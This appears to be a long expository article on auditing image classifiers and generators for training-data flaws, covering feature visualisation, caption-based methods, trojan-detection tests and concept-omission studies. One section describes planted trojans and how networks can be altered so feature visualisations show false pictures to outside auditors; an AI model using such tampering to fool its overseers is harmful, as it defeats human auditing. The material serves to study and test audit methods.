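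*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) is one of two recent methods that describe a classifier's preferences in words. It uses a language model to fill in the blanks of a caption and Stable Diffusion to draw the result. It then adjusts the language model's input so that later captions produce pictures with a higher activation. Finding the best caption takes about ten minutes per class. For a bias report, *DEXTER* makes 50 such pictures, captions each one and uses another language model to summarise the captions.

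DEXTER found no sled in any of the five most active features for "dog sled" in a robust ResNet-50. A broader test used 100 generated pictures per class and measured how many activated the intended class. For 15 classes with known spurious features, an average of 63 pictures made from DEXTER's captions did so, compared with 43 made from captions containing only the class name. For 15 classes without known spurious features, the averages were 88 and 86. This suggests that DEXTER added context that the classifier relied on and the class name did not supply, though results varied greatly between classes.

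DEXTER needs the classifier's weights. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities the classifier returns, so an auditor could apply it to a commercial service that provides them. In each round, an image generator makes a picture from a caption and the classifier scores it. One language model then suggests changes based on whether the score has risen or fallen, and another rewrites the caption. A class can take up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or roughly four hours, on two high-end graphics processors.

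For "snorkel", the search often found water, waves or marine animals instead of the snorkel, and for "space bar" it found general scenes of typing. To see whether such words reflected the training data, the researchers captioned 100 training photographs from each of 30 classes and compared the most frequent keywords with UNBOX's words. The match scored 0.63 for a ResNet-50 and 0.45 for a vision transformer, a different type of classifier, while random words scored 0.03. UNBOX's words therefore reflect some of the photographs' content, but they often fail to match it.

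One weakness is that a caption can only contain things that are easy to name. UNBOX had trouble with "howler monkey", a class where many ImageNet photographs have dense background foliage with subtle textures that are hard to describe.

Researchers have also begun to apply feature visualisation to image generators. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts the optimisation to the compressed form in which many diffusion models process images, so that an auditor can visualise features inside the generator.

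### Content that comes from the prior

The prior is whatever makes the search favour realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues show that many versions of feature visualisation amount to increasing

log p(y | x) + log p(x)

where p(y | x) is the classifier's probability for class y, and p(x) is how likely the prior considers the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "dumbbell" a probability of 0.95 for a picture of a dumbbell alone and 0.90 for one with an arm. If the prior considers the picture with the arm ten times as likely, that picture wins by 9.0 to 0.95. The optimised image will show an arm even though the arm slightly lowers the classifier's score.

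The arm would then reflect the generator's training data rather than the classifier's. This is a serious problem for an audit because Stable Diffusion learned from captioned web images, and many spurious co-occurrences in ImageNet are probably common on the web too.

Auditors can check for this by generating pictures from the same caption without the classifier. If the arm appears just as often, there is no evidence that the classifier contributed to it. They can also try to mislead the search by starting from a wrong word. When Carnemolla and colleagues did this with DEXTER, using words such as "lion" for the class "tiger", the search still recovered features of the right class. This suggests that the starting caption does not determine the result, but the generator could still have a bias that affects every picture.

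A strong prior does not always override the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network trained on ImageNet photographs whose colour channels were in the wrong order, a fault that accuracy scores might not reveal. Images optimised for this network with a generator as the prior showed the same wrong colours, which made the fault in the training data visible.

A prior can also remove content. Smoothness penalties weaken fine patterns, which could include faint watermarks, and a generator that rarely produces watermarks might have left them out of the "granny smith" images. Boreiko and colleagues changed the pixels directly, without a generator, so that the changes would come from the classifier alone.

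## How well visualisations find planted flaws

With the feeders, watermarks and shark cages, somebody noticed something odd in an image and then found it in the training photographs. These successes don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other co-occurrences in the same data the images failed to reveal. Researchers can measure the error rate by planting a flaw in a model or its data. Because they know what they planted, they can count misses and false alarms as well as hits.

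### Hidden triggers in an ImageNet classifier

A trojan is a planted flaw in which some feature of an image, the trigger, makes a classifier give an unrelated label. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put 12 trojans into a ResNet-50 in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They altered a small share of the ImageNet photographs, chose the wrong labels at random, and trained the network for two more passes through the modified data.

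| Type of trigger | Change to the training data | How often the trigger worked on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry) | Pasted the patch into 1 image in 3,000 and changed the label | 92–98% |
| Style (jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain) | Redrew 1 image in 3,000 in that style and changed the label | 82–100% |
| Natural feature (fork, apple, sandwich, donut) | Changed the label of about 1 image in 1,500, all of which already contained the object | 31–43% |

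In a corpus the size of ImageNet, 1 in 3,000 is about 430 images and 1 in 1,500 is about 850.

The natural-feature trojans most resemble a spurious co-occurrence. After training on photographs of forks labelled "cicada", the network labelled about 31% of new pictures containing a fork as cicadas. But the training photographs did not show cicadas, so the fork was the best clue to the label. In an ordinary co-occurrence, the labelled object is also in the picture, and the network can learn from both objects.

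Casper and colleagues tested nine methods for synthesising images that might reveal the triggers. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which visualised either the class output or ten inner neurons that strongly affected it, using either a Fourier parameterisation or a pattern-producing network. The other five came from research on attacking classifiers or detecting such attacks. Several of these search for a patch that produces the target label when pasted into other photographs. One of them, the robust feature-level adversary, uses an image generator to make the patch, so the patch tends to look like an object.

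The researchers then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The groups that saw only one method's images all chose correctly less than half the time on average.

The choice of parameterisation made a large difference. Visualising the class output with a pattern-producing network was among the better methods, as were robust feature-level adversaries. Casper and colleagues found no convincing evidence that either Fourier version worked, although this parameterisation is common in feature visualisation. An auditor who finds nothing with one kind of visualisation should try another before drawing any conclusion.

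Images of inner neurons helped less than images of the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and that looking at several neurons individually produces distracting features. No method worked in general for the style triggers. People who saw images from all nine methods did best on average, but their lead was not statistically significant.

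These scores probably overstate how well the images would work in an audit. An auditor has no list of eight options that includes the right answer, and would have to recognise a fork in a distorted image meant to show a cicada, with no hint to look for one.

### Finding triggers without a list

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an entry by Yun and colleagues beat the earlier survey's best score of 49%. The network also contained four natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants could use any method to name the triggers, but had no list of options to choose from.

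| Wrong label | Secret trigger | Entries that named it, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 5 |
| Drum | Carrot | 3 |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 4 |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 3 |

Two entries identified all four trojans, a much better result than the 2023 results would suggest. The competition's organisers concluded that current methods can find patch and natural-feature trojans. Style trojans remained very difficult to find.

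Both entries that named all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which an auditor of a training corpus rarely has. One, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a class output is to a concept given only by its name. It ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was. The other trained an image generator to make misleading patches and also looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. This comparison is well suited to finding a trojan that someone added later. It would be much less useful for finding the arm in "dumbbell", because any network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same association.

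Prototype Generation was the entry closest to ordinary feature visualisation. It optimised pixels directly, with weak penalties and a term that encouraged varied images, and found three of the four triggers. Its developers warn that strong natural features of a class tend to obscure subtler ones such as trojans. They changed what the method optimised to reduce this problem, but it was still visible in their images.

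For "punching bag", one competition entry answered boxing gloves when the planted answer was a potted plant. The organisers scored this as a miss, but boxing gloves probably appear in many photographs of punching bags, so the entry may have found a real co-occurrence in ImageNet that they had not planted. A planted-flaw test can reliably score whether a method found the planted flaw, but an answer that looks like a false alarm may still be correct.

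### Automated search by an AI agent

More recent work automates the search. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, describe SAIA, a language model that investigates a classifier by running experiments on it. It works as follows:

1. SAIA proposes a feature that the classifier might depend on, such as a classroom for "teacher".
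2. It generates or edits pictures to test the idea and records the classifier's scores.
3. When it has a conclusion, it generates new pictures of the object with and without the feature.
4. If the scores for the two sets are not far enough apart, it revises the conclusion and starts again.

SAIA usually stopped after two to four rounds. To test it, the researchers built 130 simulated classifiers with 18 kinds of dependence. Each one combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score if some condition is not met. For example, a simulated bird detector might give high scores only to birds on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores better than those of an otherwise similar agent that did not check its conclusions. Weaker dependences were harder to describe with all the methods.

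The most relevant results for an audit come from ten further classifiers that each depended on two features. When a classifier required both features together, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, SAIA identified both in four out of five cases. When either feature was enough, it identified both in only one out of five. The researchers suggest that it stopped once it had found one. This could easily happen in a real audit, since "great white shark" depended on both diving cages and the surface of the water.

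SAIA also did worse on unexpected dependences, such as when an apron detector responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think this is partly because biases in the language model behind SAIA limit the hypotheses it tries. This is a weakness when the purpose is to find unexpected faults. The test is also limited because the simulated classifiers were not trained on flawed data. It measures how well SAIA finds a dependence in a classifier, but not whether a fault in the training data would have produced that dependence.

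SAIA has also found dependences in ordinary models. YOLOv8, a model that detects objects in road scenes, gave higher scores to pedestrians when there was a crosswalk. This is probably because pedestrians and crosswalks often appear together in its training data, but confirming it would require counting how often they do.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Casper and colleagues caution that trojans may be much easier to find than natural faults, because planting a trojan tends to create a strong association between the trigger and the label. A patch that works 98% of the time is an extreme case. The natural-feature trojans were weaker and may be a better guide to what an auditor can expect.

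Planted flaws may be harder to find in one respect. Most people could guess without seeing any image that dumbbells go with arms, but nobody would guess that forks go with cicadas. Planted flaws are therefore a good test of whether an image conveys information. A correct guess about a natural co-occurrence is weak evidence that the visualisation helped, unless people who did not see it guess correctly less often.

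How strongly a network learns a planted pattern depends partly on how many examples it has seen, and very few can be enough. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added patterns to a few training images of one class in three ten-class datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how many became more likely to get that class's label by over 10 percentage points. For a pattern of strong random noise covering the whole image, one to three training examples were enough to produce a clear effect. Small, localised patterns generally had less effect.

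Noise patterns are artificial, so Yang and colleagues also tested natural settings such as autumn or grass. They removed every training photograph with a given setting, then put some back, all from one chosen class. When they put back ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training data, a ResNet-50 mislabelled significantly more pictures with that setting as the chosen class in five of nine trials. So if an image optimised for "airplane" contains autumn leaves, as few as ten aeroplane photographs might show autumn, provided no other class has autumn photographs.

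A network can also depend on a feature before the dependence is easy to see. Yang and colleagues added a small pattern to one corner of 0, 10, 100 or 2,000 images in a training set of handwritten digits, trained a simple network on each version, and plotted the largest weight leading out of each pixel. The corner was darker in the plots when more images contained the pattern. These plots show weights and are not feature visualisations, and none of these experiments establishes how many examples of a co-occurrence are needed before a feature visualisation shows it.

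### Cues that nobody has named

The secret triggers were at least recognisable objects, and the entrants knew they were looking for triggers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when people do not know there is anything to find. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding one of three cues to the images in a single class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as flawed only if adding the cue to other images produced that class's label more than 85% of the time.

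The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: those that highlight the important parts of an image, those that measure how sensitive a class is to a concept the user supplies, and those that rank the training examples that most influenced a prediction. They did not test feature visualisation. They asked 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

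People who had not heard about possible spurious cues gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Those given explanations were less confident in the classifier but did not clearly reject it. Among people who had heard about the cues, only the group using the concept method rejected it, with a median of 2. Users of that method must supply the concept themselves, so it can confirm a suspicion about a tag but cannot suggest one.

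The highlighting methods also raised false alarms, often marking the tag in an X-ray even when the classifier did not depend on it. The blurred background was hard to reveal with any of the methods, as were the style triggers in the trojan tests. Changes that affect the whole image seem hard for people to identify, perhaps because there is no single object to name.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion. It presents a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some may be effective. For an auditor using feature visualisation, the study of 200 people is only indirect evidence, since an optimised image can show a cue that is in none of the auditor's photographs, though the auditor still has to recognise the cue as a fault.

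### Networks trained without a class

All the tests so far concern something that is in the training data. The nearest test of a coverage gap is in *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022), which compared 12 normal ResNet-50 networks, differing only in the random numbers used in training, with 24 abnormal ones. Three of the abnormal networks were each trained without photographs of one ImageNet class (backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel). Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on the missing class was zero.

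The feature-visualisation method in the test is called a caricature. It starts with a photograph x and records the activations f(x) in one layer of the network. It then searches for an image x′ that maximises the product f(x′) · f(x). This image exaggerates whatever the layer responded to in the photograph.

To decide whether a network was abnormal, Denain and Steinhardt made the same visualisation with every network and measured how different the results looked. If z is the visualisation from the suspect network and z₁ to z₁₂ are those from the normal networks, the anomaly score is

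A = (average distance from z to each zᵢ) / (average distance between pairs zᵢ, zⱼ)

A score of 1.3 means that the suspect network's visualisation is 30% further from the normal networks' visualisations than those are from each other. Each network's final score was an average over 50 random ImageNet images and, for caricatures, also over seven layers. A method detected a suspect network if that network's average score was higher than those of all 12 normal networks.

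Caricatures and four highlighting methods detected nearly all the networks whose ordinary accuracy had fallen sharply, but an accuracy test would have revealed most of those anyway. The table shows how many networks with subtler faults each method detected. "Spurious cue" means some or all of the training images had their class number printed in a corner, and "blurred faces" means the faces in the training images were obscured.

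| Method | Trojans (6) | Spurious cue (4) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No method detected any of the three networks with a missing class. When Denain and Steinhardt repeated the test with two other measures of visual distance, two of the highlighting methods each detected one network in at least one version of the test, but caricatures still detected none.

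The averaging may explain some of these failures. A random sample of 50 images from 1,000 classes has only about a 5% chance of including the missing class. A network could respond very strangely to backpacks without changing its average score much.

A second test avoids this problem. Denain and Steinhardt took 40 photographs from the missing class and 40 from other classes, and measured the probability that a random photograph from the missing class had a higher anomaly score than a random one from the other classes. Chance is 50%. Across seven layers and three networks, caricatures scored between 32% and 67%. Only Grad-CAM (81%) and its guided version (74%) exceeded 70%, and only for the spaniel. Averaging therefore does not fully explain the poor results.

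Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing one class has little effect on the features a network learns, because classes share most of them. A network trained without photographs of backpacks still learns features for straps, zips and fabric from other photographs. If this is right, small coverage gaps will usually be hard to find by looking at a classifier's internal features.

The researchers designed the tests to be easy. Real networks differ in far more than their random numbers, and half of the trojans involved altering 30% to 50% of the training data. The researchers therefore treat failure as strong evidence against a method and success as weak evidence for it.

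But they did not try the most obvious visualisation for this fault, an image optimised for the missing class's own output. That image might well look strange, since the network never saw an example of the class. Even so, the approach would only work for a gap that has a label. If a corpus has no photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor, the network still has a "dumbbell" output, but it has no "dumbbell on the floor" output to visualise.

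### When the visualisation does not match the network

Planted flaws can also test whether a visualisation can hide what a network does. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered classifiers so that feature visualisation produced pictures of their choosing. One method adds a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that appear during optimisation. The circuit passes on the original neuron's response to a photograph, but substitutes a different response to an artificial image. With this method, they could make every class output of a network show an unrelated picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 give nearly the same image without changing accuracy.

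In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) produced false visualisations of a feature without changing the network's architecture. The real photographs that most strongly activated the altered feature stayed largely the same, so comparing them with the visualisation can expose the manipulation.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such deception may rarely be plausible, but they conclude that feature visualisation is unreliable for auditors who did not train the network. The deception matters mainly when a developer has a reason to mislead an outside auditor.

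They also checked an unaltered network, Inception-V1. If an image optimised for "cat" represents what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. They measured this similarity in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. An optimised image can therefore activate the right output while producing different activity in earlier layers than photographs do. The check covers one network and one visualisation method, but an auditor can repeat it on any classifier with a few photographs per class.

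A better optimiser would not solve the problem. Suppose a neuron's response f(x) ranges from f_min to f_max, and a perfect visualisation gives the images that produce these two extremes. Someone who ignores the images and always predicts a response halfway between the extremes will never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any network there is another with the same two extreme images that behaves very differently on other inputs.

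This worst-case result does not establish how often a trained network would mislead an auditor in practice, and the trojan tests suggest that visualisations are often informative. But the result does show what a visualisation leaves out. Even an accurate image of a dumbbell with an arm does not show how the network responds to a dumbbell without one, so the auditor has to find a photograph of a dumbbell alone and test the network on it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining it with other methods, including real images from the dataset.

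## Finding concepts missing from generated images

A classifier has no output for "dumbbell on the floor", but a text-to-image model accepts the phrase as a caption, so an auditor can request suspected content directly. Finding omissions that nobody suspects takes a broader comparison of generated and real images:

1. Collect real images with captions.
2. Give each caption to the generator and keep the picture it makes.
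3. Describe the real and the generated pictures with the same list of concepts.
4. Compare how often, or how strongly, each concept appears in the two sets.

If a concept appears less often in generated images than in real ones, the interpretation depends on where the real images came from. If they came from the training corpus, the concept is in the data and the model has dropped it. If the corpus is closed and the auditor has to use other photographs, the model may have dropped the concept, or the training data may contain little or none of it. Comparisons with the training corpus show how readily generators lose content, which helps an auditor of a closed model interpret an absence.

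### Earlier measures of omission

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, made this comparison for GANs that generate scenes without captions. They used a network that labels each pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, and compared the average area of each kind in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. To see how much difference could be due to chance, they compared two random sets of 10,000 real bedroom photographs and found only small differences.

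Three GANs trained on the same bedroom photographs left out objects to different degrees. Bau and colleagues gave each model a single score for how far its images differed from the photographs, combining differences in the average area each type of object covered with differences in how those areas varied. The oldest model scored 428, the next 85 and the newest 23. Beds, curtains and cushions took up too little of the oldest model's images. The newest model matched the photographs on these objects but generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. An auditor with only the oldest model's images might have wrongly concluded that curtains were scarce in the training photographs.

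Bau and colleagues then took photographs containing an object the generator omits and searched for the closest picture that its later layers could produce. These layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce an object, neither can the whole generator. In the reconstructions, large human figures and fences disappeared completely while the rest of the scene remained. Someone looking at the samples may therefore see no smudge or distortion where an object was dropped.

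Another test is to train a classifier only on generated images and measure its accuracy on real photographs of each class. If every generated dumbbell came with an arm, the classifier might fail to recognise a dumbbell without one, and its accuracy for that class would fall. Unrealistic textures could also lower accuracy, so a low score does not prove that content is missing. Newer generators still have the problem, and *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) investigates why modern text-to-image models are unreliable sources of training data.

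Precision, recall and coverage summarise a whole set of images. Software first converts every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Coverage is the share of real images whose nearest generated image is closer than their k-th nearest real image, where k is a small number such as 5. Low recall or coverage suggests that the generator has left something out, but an auditor still has to find out what is missing.

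### Comparing 32,000 concepts

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the fixed list of objects with concepts that software finds automatically. They took 10,000 real images with captions from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. They then generated counterparts with four text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky.

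To describe the pictures, they first used DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. A single feature rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by learning a dictionary of directions d₁ to d_K and rebuilding each picture's features a as a weighted sum of a few of them:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

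Here K is 32,000. The weights z are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero for any one picture. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the rebuilt features as close as possible to the originals. Because each picture's features are rebuilt from only a few directions, each direction tends to represent something recognisable, such as a bird feeder. People can name a direction by looking at the pictures where its weight is highest.

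Ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn quite different dictionaries from different random starting values. Bohacek and colleagues used a version that builds every direction as a weighted average of features from its training data, which makes the dictionary more stable.

Let ξ_k be the weight, or activation, of concept k in a picture. The score for that concept is

δ(k) = σ(average ξ_k in generated images − average ξ_k in real images)

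where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means that the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about −2.2, since ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. The paper calls ξ an energy, and the sign in one of its formulas is inconsistent with the others, but reading ξ as the strength of activation fits the way the paper interprets its results.

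The score depends on the size of the difference, not the proportion lost. If a concept's average activation is 3.0 in the real images and 0.5 in the generated ones, the difference is −2.5 and the score is 0.08, so the concept counts as suppressed. A concept that averaged 1.0 in the real images and vanished from the generated ones would score 0.27 and would not count. An auditor should therefore also compare the share of real and generated images in which each concept is active. This would also help distinguish concepts that appear less often from those that appear just as often but smaller or fainter, since either change can lower the average.

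### What the generators left out and added

The generators suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated others such as palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. ImageNet classifiers had relied too heavily on bird feeders, but someone judging LAION-5B by these generators' images would have underestimated how common feeders are in it.

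Bohacek and colleagues found that the scores for all four models were skewed towards omission. Skewness is negative when the longer tail is on the suppressed side, and it was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky. These figures describe the shape of the distribution, not how many concepts each model lost.

Bohacek and colleagues counted the real images in which each concept was active and found that rare concepts tended to differ more between real and generated images than common ones did, especially the rare concepts that the models underproduced. This fits the earlier evidence that models need several hundred pictures of a person or style to learn it. A concept's absence from the samples is therefore some evidence that it is rare in the training data. But 10,000 images contain few examples of a rare concept, as Bohacek and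 colleagues acknowledge, so some of the pattern may be due to chance. Comparing two sets of real images, as Bau and colleagues did, would show how much.

Some of the largest mismatches between a real picture and its generated counterpart occurred because the caption was vague or wrong. If a caption mentions only a garden, for example, the model may not draw the feeder that is in the photograph. This should affect the averages for real and generated pictures much less, because a model that had learned the data faithfully would add feeders to gardens about as often as they appear in photographs with such captions. Strong guidance could still make the averages differ by favouring the most typical garden.

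A very close match can also be misleading. In some of the pairs with the smallest differences, the generated picture appeared to repeat a memorised layout, such as a clothing outline, that probably occurs many times in the training data.

Bohacek and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of post-training that uses pairs of outputs to train a model to favour the one people preferred. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without DPO, measuring the distance between each generated image's concept activations and those of its real counterpart. With DPO, the median distance was lower and the distances varied less, so the generated images were closer to the real ones. The closer match is somewhat surprising, since other researchers have argued that post-training makes outputs less varied.

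Both findings could be true. A model that follows captions more closely will produce pictures nearer to the originals, even if ten pictures made from the same caption now look more alike. The comparison matches each real image with one generated image, so it cannot detect this loss of variety. It also covers only one model, which is too little evidence to assume that preference training generally brings samples closer to the corpus.

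### Comparing several models

Bohacek and colleagues took the real images from LAION-5B, so the concepts in this study are in the data. A concept missing from the generated images is therefore more likely to be a dropped mode than a coverage gap, although the developers may have filtered some images out before training. An auditor who cannot see the corpus could not tell a dropped mode from a coverage gap.

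Comparing models can help separate omissions caused by the training corpus from those caused by the model. If the corpus caused most omissions, models trained on the same corpus should omit the same things. The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which are closely related, had a correlation of 0.82. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. The square of each correlation is the share of the variation in one model's scores that the other's can account for, which is about 67% for the two Stable Diffusion models, 17% for the pair with PixArt and 21% for the pair with Kandinsky. Much of the pattern therefore seems to come from the model and not from the data.

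The training data could still explain some of the difference. Bohacek and colleagues describe all four models as trained on LAION-5B, but developers may select different parts of the dataset, rewrite its captions or add other images. Chance variation in each model's pictures also lowers the correlations. Using the same real images for every model raises them, because each model's scores subtract the same averages. If feeders were unusually common by chance in those 10,000 images, all four models would appear to underproduce them.

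The individual examples are easier to interpret. Three of the models drew "pan" accurately, but Kandinsky left it out. An auditor who had seen only Kandinsky's pictures could have learned most quickly that pans were probably in the corpus by testing a model trained on similar data.

A coverage gap is more likely when several models omit the same thing, but it is far from certain. All four models failed to reproduce solid white on documents, even though captions referred to it and the real images showed it. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that the design of the models or biases in the data may be responsible. Newer models also have trouble with plain areas of colour. *Exploring the AI Obedience* (2026) examines why a picture of one pure colour is harder to generate than a cyberpunk scene. It proposes that exact values drift towards familiar clusters in the training data and that habitual layouts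 override specific instructions. If that is right, plain white pages could be common in the training data and still be hard to generate.

Exaggeration appears to be more uniform across models. Bohacek and colleagues looked for concepts that only one model exaggerated and found no clear example. Even so, exaggerated concepts are not a reliable guide to the corpus, because by definition they are more prominent in generated pictures than in real ones.

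### The full wine glass

The best-known example of a supposed gap is a wine glass filled to the brim. Older image generators usually drew it partly full, however clearly the user asked. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks* page still includes the request as a test and says that "almost every wine photo in training data shows a glass a third full". Liverpool Hope University's *Expert comment* gives a similar explanation, but describes the glasses in the training data as half full. The explanation is plausible because people seldom fill wine glasses to the brim, but neither page gives a count from a training corpus.

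The failure has also become less common. In *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one participant wrote that the problem was with the older DALL-E model and no longer seemed to be an issue with its successor. A forum post is weak evidence, but *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) also found improvement. It gave ChatGPT three attempts at each of a set of odd requests. ChatGPT failed on 11 of them in November 2024 and had improved very substantially by July 2025. This doesn't show what caused the original failures, since the newer model may have had both different training data and a better way of following instructions.

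The closest scholarly test concerns containers and surfaces that should be empty. In *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025) wrote or generated 200 captions such as "an empty tumbler" and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the resulting pictures. Five open models succeeded on between 19% and 38% of the captions. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because web photographs of kitchen shelves mostly show full ones, and because captions usually list what is in a picture, not what is absent. Even a corpus with thousands of pictures of empty shelves could have the second problem, since the captions might not say that the shelves are empty.

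Chen and colleagues then trained the models further on about 7,600 pictures of empty objects. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the five models, generated all the pictures, and GPT-4o-mini filtered out the failures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved from 38% to 54% after training on its own filtered pictures, and Flux, another of the models, improved from 19% to 56%. GPT-4o-mini also judged the results, which could have inflated the gains, but a separate automatic score rose for every model too.

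The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result is the most informative for an audit. The model generated its own extra training pictures, so it could already draw many empty objects, but not reliably on request. An auditor who tried each caption once would have recorded a failure for about six in ten captions and might have mistaken many of these failures for gaps in the training data.

### Clocks at ten past ten

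Clocks are easier to score than wine glasses because the angles of the hands are either right or wrong. Advertisers have shown watches at 10:10 for decades, and image generators tend to do the same. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 models in October 2026 by requesting pictures of three identical clocks. When the caption gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

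Cazzaniga then asked the 20 newest models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. A time counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the correct position and the hour hand was roughly right. Two AI models read the dials without being shown the requested times, and their readings agreed for 96% of them.

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
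| No time given | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Positions of the hands in words | 30% | 18% |
| Positions in words, plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Two of the models could not accept a drawing, so the last row covers 18.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT 2.5 image model drew every requested time correctly in every picture, with or without the drawing, so some image generators can now draw times other than 10:10. MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 when it had only a caption, whether the caption gave the time in digits or described the hands. It got all nine pictures right when it also had the drawing, so it was able to draw times such as 2:35.

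Ideogram 4.5's default output is a poor guide to how well it follows requests. When Cazzaniga repeated the test on a second platform without specifying a time, only 2 of the model's 54 clocks showed 10:10. But none of its 18 pictures was fully correct when the caption gave the times in digits, while 17 were when the model was given the drawing. An auditor who checked only the default clocks would have missed this weakness, and one who checked only whether the model follows requests might have wrongly blamed the failures on an excess of 10:10 in the data.

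In six pictures from an earlier round of the test, the model wrote the requested time in digits on the dial, for instance in a date window, but left the hands at 10:10. These pictures show that the process can break down when the model has to turn digits into angles.

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, applied a stricter standard to four older models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Flux.1. Both hands had to be within 6° of the correct angle, or one minute for the minute hand. Fewer than 1% of the clocks met this standard. Hands pointing in random directions would meet it about 0.1% of the time, since each hand has a 12-in-360 chance of being close enough. The researchers then adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1 to accept the two hands' angles as numbers and trained it on clocks covering the whole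 twelve hours. Its accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks.

That improvement does not show whether the original corpus lacked such clocks, because the added training supplied them along with a new way of specifying the time. The drawing in Cazzaniga's test also supplied the missing arrangement. Cazzaniga considers it plausible that the tendency to show 10:10 comes from the training photographs but did not test this. The advertising convention makes it likely that 10:10 is overrepresented in web images, but only counting the clock faces in a corpus would show whether other times are missing.

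Rewording a request is an easy check to make before suspecting a gap in the training data, although it did not help with the clocks. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of difficult tests for image models, used language models to rewrite the captions given to GPT-Image-2.5. One rewriter made almost no difference. Another raised the strict score from 14.9 to 33.0 with the image model unchanged, so the original wording accounted for many of the failures.

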